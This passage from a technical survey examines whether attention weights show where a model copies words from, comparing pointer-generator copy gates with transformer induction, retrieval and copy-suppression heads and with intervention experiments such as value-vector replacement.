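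In a real network the gate and the generation route don't stay fixed, because See and colleagues use the same weights to form the context vector. Moving 0.60 of the attention from cell i to cell j changes that vector by

0.60 × (hⱼ − hᵢ)

and the context vector feeds both P_vocab and the gate. The input to the sigmoid that produces p_gen therefore changes by 0.60 × w_c · (hⱼ − hᵢ). If w_c · (hⱼ − hᵢ) happens to be 2, the input rises by 1.2. That takes p_gen from 0.50 to 0.77 and lowers the copy gate to 0.23. With P_vocab still at 0.40, "2003" would have a probability of 0.31 instead of 0.20. But if the new context vector also lowered P_vocab to 0.10, the probability would be only 0.08. One has to run the network to find out.

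Words outside the vocabulary are the exception. Moving all the attention away from "abe forsythe" lowers its probability from 0.855 to zero, because its vocabulary term is zero whatever the gate's value. If such a word appears in only one cell, the output must depend on that cell's attention weight, and no experiment is needed to show this.

Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018), in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, changed the copy weights of a trained pointer-generator to improve its summaries. A separate classifier estimated how likely each word of a news article was to belong in the summary. If the estimate was too low, they set the word's copy weight to zero and rescaled the other weights. The network could no longer copy that word but could still generate it.

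Without the blocking, one summary described Angela Merkel "and her husband, chemistry professor joachim sauer" on "their annual easter trip". With it, the summary lost the husband's name and profession and the word "annual". Gehrmann and colleagues often saw the network generate a blocked word from its vocabulary, and often saw it use a different word instead. The formula predicts this, since the network can still generate a blocked word that is in its vocabulary, but not a rare name outside it. They don't report how often each happened, or the gate values that would show whether the blocked words that still appeared were the ones that got little of their probability from copying.

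### Moving, deleting and replacing

A researcher can move the attention, delete the cell, or replace the cell's content and see whether the output changes to match. The table shows the expected result of each intervention for four ways the network could have written "2003". It assumes that the cell affects the decoder only through attention, and that the network writes a different word when nothing supports the original one.

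| How the network wrote "2003" | Move the copy weights only | Move the weights on both routes | Delete the cell | Replace "2003" with "1987" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied it from this cell | Changes | Changes | Changes | "1987" |
| Generated it using this cell's vector | Stays | Changes | Changes | "1987" |
| Generated it from habit, without using the cell | Stays | Stays | Stays | "2003" |
| Copied it when "2003" was in two cells | Depends where the weight goes | Depends where the weight goes | Probably stays | "1987" if this cell had more weight |

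A pointer-generator's formula uses the attention weights separately in the copy term and the context vector, so either use can be changed without the other. Changing the weights in the copy term while keeping the original ones in the context vector is the only intervention here that separates copying from generating with the cell's help. Changing them in both places shows that the output depends on attention, but not through which of the two.

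Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, doubt that changing attention weights can support causal claims, and conclude that attention layers over text can't provide causal explanations. They use a philosophical theory of causation that requires an intervention to be "surgical", meaning that it changes the supposed cause without affecting the outcome in any other way. Their argument draws on experiments with classifiers, and it is less convincing for the copy term, where one can change a single weight and calculate the effect exactly. It is more convincing when a researcher wants to attribute a result to copying but the change to the weights also altered the context vector and the gate.

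Overriding weights can also put a network into a state it never reaches by itself, as the commas in Moradi's zero-weight test may illustrate. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a partial remedy for transformers, which is to replace an attention head's output with its average over a dataset instead of with zero. They also warn about redundancy. If two heads do the same job, switching off either one may change little, while switching off both may change a lot. An output word that stays the same when one head is changed may therefore still depend on attention.

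Deleting the cell avoids artificial weights, since the network computes its own attention for the shortened row. If "2003" disappears from the output, the output depended on the cell, though the deletion doesn't show whether the network copied the year or generated it. If "2003" is still there, the network may have taken it from another cell or produced it from patterns learned in training. Deletion can also change the sentence so much that there is no matching step to compare. For example, without a year in the row, Table2Seq might end its sentence after the film title.

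Replacing a cell's content gives the clearest evidence of where the output came from. If the network writes "1987" after a cell is changed to that year, it almost certainly took the year from that cell, because nothing else in the row would suggest it. But this doesn't prove that attention carried the year. Table2Seq, for example, starts its decoder from the average of all the column vectors, so a cell can influence the output even if it receives no attention.

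*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applies the method to models that judge whether a statement follows from a table, using tables with values swapped in from other tables. Changing a value can change the correct answer, so three annotators edited more than 1,800 tables by hand to reverse that answer. Replacing a copied year requires no hand editing, because the expected output is the replacement year. Researchers can also make a similar replacement inside a language model by exchanging its internal representation of a name.

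The replacement should be realistic. *Investigating the Robustness of Natural Language Generation from Logical Forms* (2022) reports experiments on models that turn formal statements about tables into sentences. Training on examples whose column headers had been swapped for other real headers improved the models much more than training on examples with random strings as headers. This finding concerns training, not testing, but it suggests that models treat nonsense differently from ordinary content.

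If a pointer-generator writes an invented word that is in the cell but outside its vocabulary, it must have copied the word. But the gate between copying and generating depends on the context vector, which depends on what is in the cell, so the network may copy an invented word and still generate "2003" from its vocabulary.

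## Copying in language models that have no copy mechanism

Most language models have no gate and no copy distribution, yet they can repeat a surname from a document they have just read. These models are transformers, so any copying has to go through their ordinary attention heads. A head's attention weights determine only where it reads, while another part of the head determines what it writes. The output can raise, lower or leave unchanged the probability of the word the head attends to.

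### Where a head reads and what it writes

A transformer keeps a vector xⱼ for each token j, and every layer adds its output to these vectors. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the current position with a stored vector u_w for each vocabulary word w. This gives the word's logit, a score that the final softmax turns into a probability.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write the output of one head at position t as

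outputₜ = αₜ₁W_O W_V x₁ + … + αₜₙW_O W_V xₙ

where W_V produces the value vectors and W_O turns the result into something the head can add to the vector at position t. The weights α come from two other matrices, which produce the queries and keys, so where a head reads is separate from what it writes. If we ignore a rescaling step before the softmax, the head directly adds this amount to the logit of w:

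αₜ₁c₁(w) + … + αₜₙcₙ(w), where cⱼ(w) = u_w · W_O W_V xⱼ

An attention map shows α and leaves out c, as it did for Lopardo and colleagues' one-layer classifier. Suppose three heads attend to "2003" with weights of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.80, and that their values of c for the word "2003" are 0.1, 8 and −3. They add 0.09, 1.6 and −2.4 to its logit. The head with the dimmest square does the most to promote the word, and one with a bright square works against it. (The translation networks that attended to end markers with near-zero value vectors had a c close to 0 for every word. AT2's coefficients partly make up for the missing factor, but each head has just one coefficient for all inputs.)

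For a small model, one can multiply the weight matrices to get a table of how attending to each token changes the logit of every possible next token. A head copies if attending to a token usually raises that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues tested this with the table's eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and by this test 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. They caution that a table with only positive eigenvalues can still contain tokens that lower their own logits, so the test shows copying only on average.

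Even a copying head may attend to a token other than the one it writes. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, " Ralph" with a leading space was a single token, but "Ralph" without it was split into "R" and "alph". When the current token was "R", some heads attended to an earlier " Ralph" and promoted "alph". The separation between where a head attends and what it writes also causes a characteristic error. A head that promotes "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also promote "bay" after "keep … in", because what it writes depends only on the token it attends to, "keep".

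### Induction heads

A model can continue a phrase by finding where the phrase occurred before. Suppose a text contains "abe forsythe" and later "abe" again, with each name a single token. An attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to the vector at "forsythe". At the second "abe", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that information to attend to "forsythe", the token that followed "abe" earlier, and raises its logit.

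*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties and tests for them on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's logit. Because the sequence is random, the model can't predict the next token from what it memorized in training. An attention map shows only the first property.

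Researchers often measure only where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and average the attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the same score with 1,000 tokens. A head could score highly and still write nothing useful. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) sets the output of selected heads to zero without changing how they compute attention, so a head's attention map could look the same after its contribution is removed.

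Whether high-scoring heads matter depends on the task. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting later tokens better than earlier ones. Their evidence was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of a task demonstrated by examples in the prompt.

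Removing induction heads made the models worse at learning a task from ten examples. But heads with high induction scores also tended to have high function-vector scores. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of heads by function-vector score, removing the other induction heads did little more harm than removing random heads in models with over a billion parameters. The harm first attributed to induction heads, which were identified by an attention-based score, therefore probably came from heads with both roles.

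This doesn't mean that induction heads fail to copy. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing them reduced the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split between the two measures. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on an artificial sequence task to chance, while removing as many other heads had little effect.

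### Heads that copy whole words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found copying heads by intervening on their outputs instead of looking at their attention. They gave a model a repeated sequence, then scrambled the first half so that there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the intact run and inserted it into the scrambled one. If this raised the probability of the next token, the head copied tokens, and if it raised the probability of the second token of an upcoming word, the head was probably carrying the whole word.

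Token-copying heads and word-copying heads attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token-copying heads attended to "window". Its word-copying heads attended to "ane", where the model has by then assembled information about the whole word. The token with the most attention was therefore the one being copied only in the case of the token-copying heads, although both kinds of head were helping to copy the same word.

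Across all the heads of this model, the token-copying score correlated with attention to the next token at 0.63, and the word-copying score correlated with attention to the end of the word at 0.44. Attention therefore accounted for about 40% and 19% of the variation in how the heads behaved when tested. Feucht and colleagues had already multiplied the attention weights by the lengths of the value vectors, which removes some misleading bright squares from the map, so raw weights might predict the heads' behavior less well.

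Llama-2-7b could copy lists of English words with either its token-copying heads or its word-copying heads switched off, but it couldn't copy nonsense without the token-copying heads. A correct copy of an ordinary word is therefore not evidence of which kind of head produced it. With 32 token-copying heads switched off, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it had been asked to repeat, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Under the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a shorter form that did the same job. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

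### Retrieval heads

Induction heads continue a repeated phrase. In question answering, the model has to find a passage that it has not begun to repeat. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that do this, partly inspired by CopyNet. They hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. A head scored a point for each token of the hidden sentence that the model wrote while the head was attending most to that same token:

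retrieval score = tokens matched in this way / tokens in the hidden sentence

A score of 0.9 on a ten-token sentence means nine matches. The score classifies heads using the usual reading of a copy map, that the brightest square marks the source. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold.

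The classification of heads as retrieval heads was then tested on new hidden sentences. With 50 retrieval heads masked, every model's score on the test fell below 50, while masking random heads had a much smaller effect. In one example, the hidden sentence was that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With its retrieval heads masked, the model gave a fluent but wrong answer, which was to go to the beach.

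The heads' attention also helped distinguish two kinds of error. When an unmasked model gave information from the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. When it invented an answer, they attended mostly to the first token of the input, which many heads attend to by default.

Later tests with tighter controls support the finding. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) selected heads on one set of inputs and tested them on another. When retrieving a particular record from a list, a Qwen model was right 10.9% of the time without 128 selected heads and 98.1% without 128 random ones. A Gemma model was right 44.7% of the time without eight selected heads and 87.9% without eight random ones. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) masked 58 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads text and images. Heads identified in short inputs were still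 essential in long ones, where masking them reduced accuracy to 9.1% for text and zero for images.

These experiments show that models need the heads that the score selects, but not that each bright square marks the source of its word, because masking a head removes everything it does. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score finds only word-for-word copying and may overlook heads that help a model paraphrase.

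Newer methods therefore examine what a head writes. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) examines whether a head's output contains enough information to identify the image it attended to, since strong attention to the image doesn't guarantee this. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) measures how much a head's output raises the answer's logit. The paper proves that this score reduces to an attention-based one if the head writes the same amount towards the answer from every position. The score is negative if the head lowers the answer's logit, while a score based on attention alone doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers it.

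### A head that lowers the word it attends to

Some attention heads consistently lower the logit of the token they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, head 7 in layer 10. Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. The head responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On this head's attention map, "love" is bright because the head is preventing the model from copying it.

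To find out how common this was, McDougall and colleagues examined the 5% of predictions on ordinary web text that the head affected most. They counted a case as copy suppression if an earlier word was among the model's ten strongest predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten words whose logits the head lowered most. Of the cases they sampled, 80% qualified. In one, the head kept the model from writing "Adobe" again after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", where the next word was "passwords".

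The head's matrices show the same behaviour even without input text. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, if the head attends only to one token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. Chance would give about 0.02%, since the vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of" and "that". In real text, where other information is mixed into each vector, the figure was 78.24% for tokens that received more than 10% of the head's attention. The matrices that control attention are also consistent with this account. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, when the model was predicting a token, the head attended most strongly to that same token.

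McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head did except copy suppression. They kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

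effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D_removed is the average change from replacing the head's direct output with its average, and D_kept is the average change when copy suppression remains. If these were 0.100 and 0.023, for example, copy suppression would explain 77% of the head's effect. The measured figure was 76.9%.

The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression explained only 45% of the head's effect when the researchers counted the absolute change in the model's loss at each prediction. The same procedure also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads, which makes 76.9% less distinctive. When the researchers recalculated the head's attention using only the strength of the model's predictions, they recovered just 25% of its effect, or 61% after several adjustments. They therefore know more about what the head does to a word it attends to than about when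 it attends. The head's effect on the word matters more for reading an attention map, and the evidence for that effect is strong.

A reader can't always detect suppression by checking whether the bright word differs from the one the model writes. One test sentence has John and Mary going to a shop and breaks off at "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 Small correctly continues with "John". Three heads copy the name, while the suppressing heads attend to it and lower its logit, but not enough to change the answer. A suppressing head's map would then have a bright square on "John", and the retrieval score would count this as a copy.

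Suppression also complicates the experiments used to find copying heads. If researchers switch off the three heads that copy "John", the suppressing heads have less to suppress and stop making the name less likely. In this task, that response explained 39% of the model's recovery from losing the three heads. These experiments can therefore underestimate how important a copying head is when the model runs normally.

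McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of suppression in the Pythia models, but they explained the mechanism in detail for only one head.

### Replacing a name without moving the attention

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used the same two-name task to test whether heads carry a particular name. Their main example was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved versions from throughout training. Early in training, these models temporarily rank "John", the repeated name, above "Mary". At its lowest point, the official model with 160 million parameters ranked the correct name higher in only 31.7% of prompts.

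To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of one head at a time. They kept the heads whose replacement improved both the probability of the right name and a measure they call the three-name margin. They ranked these heads on separate prompts and fixed the selection before the main tests, which used other names and sentence templates. This left 12 to 22 heads in each of four models: the official models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and a separately trained 160-million-parameter model.

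The margin compares the logit of the right name with the higher of two others:

margin = logit(right name) − max[logit(repeated name), logit(unrelated name)]

Suppose the logits are 4 for "Mary", 5 for "John" and 3 for "Tom", a name that isn't in the sentence. The margin is the logit for "Mary" minus the highest other logit, so it is 4 − 5 = −1. If an intervention lowers the logit for "John" to 2, the difference between "Mary" and "John" rises by three, but the margin rises by only two, to 4 − 3 = 1, because "Tom" now has the highest other logit. Including "Tom" therefore limits how much an intervention can raise the margin just by lowering the logit for "John".

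The decisive test kept the prompt the same but replaced the selected heads' value vectors at the first mention of the repeated name with vectors from a prompt that had another name in that position. If the heads were copying from the first mention, their output should have supported the new name, whereas if they merely favoured whichever name occurred twice, it should still have supported the original.

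| Model | Heads changed | Change in original name's logit | Change in new name's logit | Change in three-name margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, trained separately | 12 | −0.478 | +0.550 | +0.412 |
| Pythia 160M | 21 | −2.025 | +2.257 | +0.972 |
| Pythia 410M | 17 | −0.732 | +0.754 | +0.596 |
| Pythia 1B | 22 | −0.364 | +0.417 | +0.212 |

In all four models, the original name's logit fell and the new name's rose by a similar amount. These logit changes are better evidence of copying than the margin, which also improved every time. The researchers had selected heads whose replacement helped the right name, so damaging those heads could have been enough to raise the margin. Damage alone wouldn't be expected to raise the logit of the particular name that the new value vectors represented.

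The replacement is also better evidence than attention, because it changed what the heads read at a position and not how strongly they attended to it. A changed output from an early head could still shift attention in later layers, but replacing the name in the prompt itself would have altered the attention as well. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) describes a related method, value zeroing, which removes a token's value vector and keeps its key and query. Zeroing can show that a position matters, but a replacement can also show which name the position supplied.

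Dahiya and Blondin tested whether any heads with similar attention would have had the same effect. They assembled 200 comparison sets of heads, matched to the selected heads on six features, including attention to each name and output size. In the official 160M model, replacing the selected heads' outputs with their average raised the correct name's logit by 1.092 relative to the repeated name's. Doing the same to the comparison sets changed this difference by −0.023 to +0.056. In the separately trained model, the best comparison set nearly matched the selected heads (0.316 against 0.319), so the selection was much less distinctive there.

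The main limitation is that these models were saved after 1,000 to 2,850 training steps, while the official ones train for 143,000. At its lowest point, the official 160M model ranked neither name first among all possible next words on 98.67% of prompts, so although the heads were copying a name into the logits, the model would seldom have written it. The test also treats each set of heads as a group, so individual heads may not copy.

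The fully trained models had learned to suppress the repeated name. In the 160M model, one head put 0.934 of its attention on the second "John" and lowered that name's logit. Replacing the head's output weakened the model's preference for "Mary". An attention map of this head would show almost all of its attention on a name that the head was making less likely.

### Adding attention to function words

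Another way to test whether attention matters is to change it deliberately. Dangal and Shakya added a constant of up to 2 to each function word's attention score before the softmax in small language models. This raised attention to function words by 16% to 24% but didn't consistently improve predictions. On a measure of how well predictions hold up as the relevant text gets further away, the model with mixed results, OPT-1.3B, gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones.

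The measured shift in attention is small for such a large bias. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the weight by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales it. Within a single head, a rise of only 16% to 24% would mean function words already held around 80% of the attention. The reported figures are averages over all layers and heads, so they can't show which heads changed or whether those heads affected the prediction.

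Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only for words five tokens back. The lack of improvement at longer distances, up to about 90 tokens, could therefore mean that attention didn't matter there or that it hardly shifted. All the models had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions.

They concluded that function words contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. One of their arguments for this doesn't work. When they tested recall of a name from 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B scored 84.0% and LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 58.5%. They took this as evidence against a link between attention and recall, but OPT's attention also declined less with distance, as we would expect if the two were linked. Their evidence that adding commas at clause boundaries improved predictions is more relevant, since a new comma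 adds a vector as well as a place to attend. But they inserted the comparison tokens at random positions, so part of the benefit may have come from where the commas were placed.

The experiment is a reasonable warning against treating average attention as a measure of influence, but it says little about copying names.

### Comparison with a pointer-generator

A pointer-generator converts attention directly into word probability, which a language model does not do. If the gate is 0.90, the same rise in the weight on "2003", from 0.50 to 0.60, adds 0.09 to the word's probability through the copy route, whatever the rest of the network does.

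| What a bright square establishes | Weights in a pointer-generator's copy term | Weights of one head in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | Raises the probability of the word in the cell if the gate is open | Can raise or lower it, or do neither |
| Size of the effect | Gate × weight, through the copy route | Weight × c, added to the logit, plus effects through later layers |
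| Word supported | The word in the cell | Possibly another word, or another piece of the same word |
| Whether a rare name needs it | Yes, if the name is outside the vocabulary and in one cell | No, because other heads and layers can supply the name |

As the last row shows, language models lack the strongest guarantee that a copy map provides. They build rare names from word pieces that are all in the vocabulary, so a model can in principle write any name without a given head attending to it.

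Even if one knows c, the effect on a word's probability depends on the other logits. The head in the earlier example that added 1.6 to the logit of "2003" multiplied the word's odds by about 5. That would raise a probability of 1% to about 5%, or one of 50% to about 83%. The square on the attention map would be the same in both cases.

Multiplying each weight by c before drawing the map would at least give every square the right sign for the head's direct effect. McDougall and colleagues found that most of the suppressing head's effect on loss in GPT-2 Small was direct, so this works well for that head. For heads that work mainly through later layers, the map would be incomplete, and finding out what they copy would require a test such as replacing value vectors.
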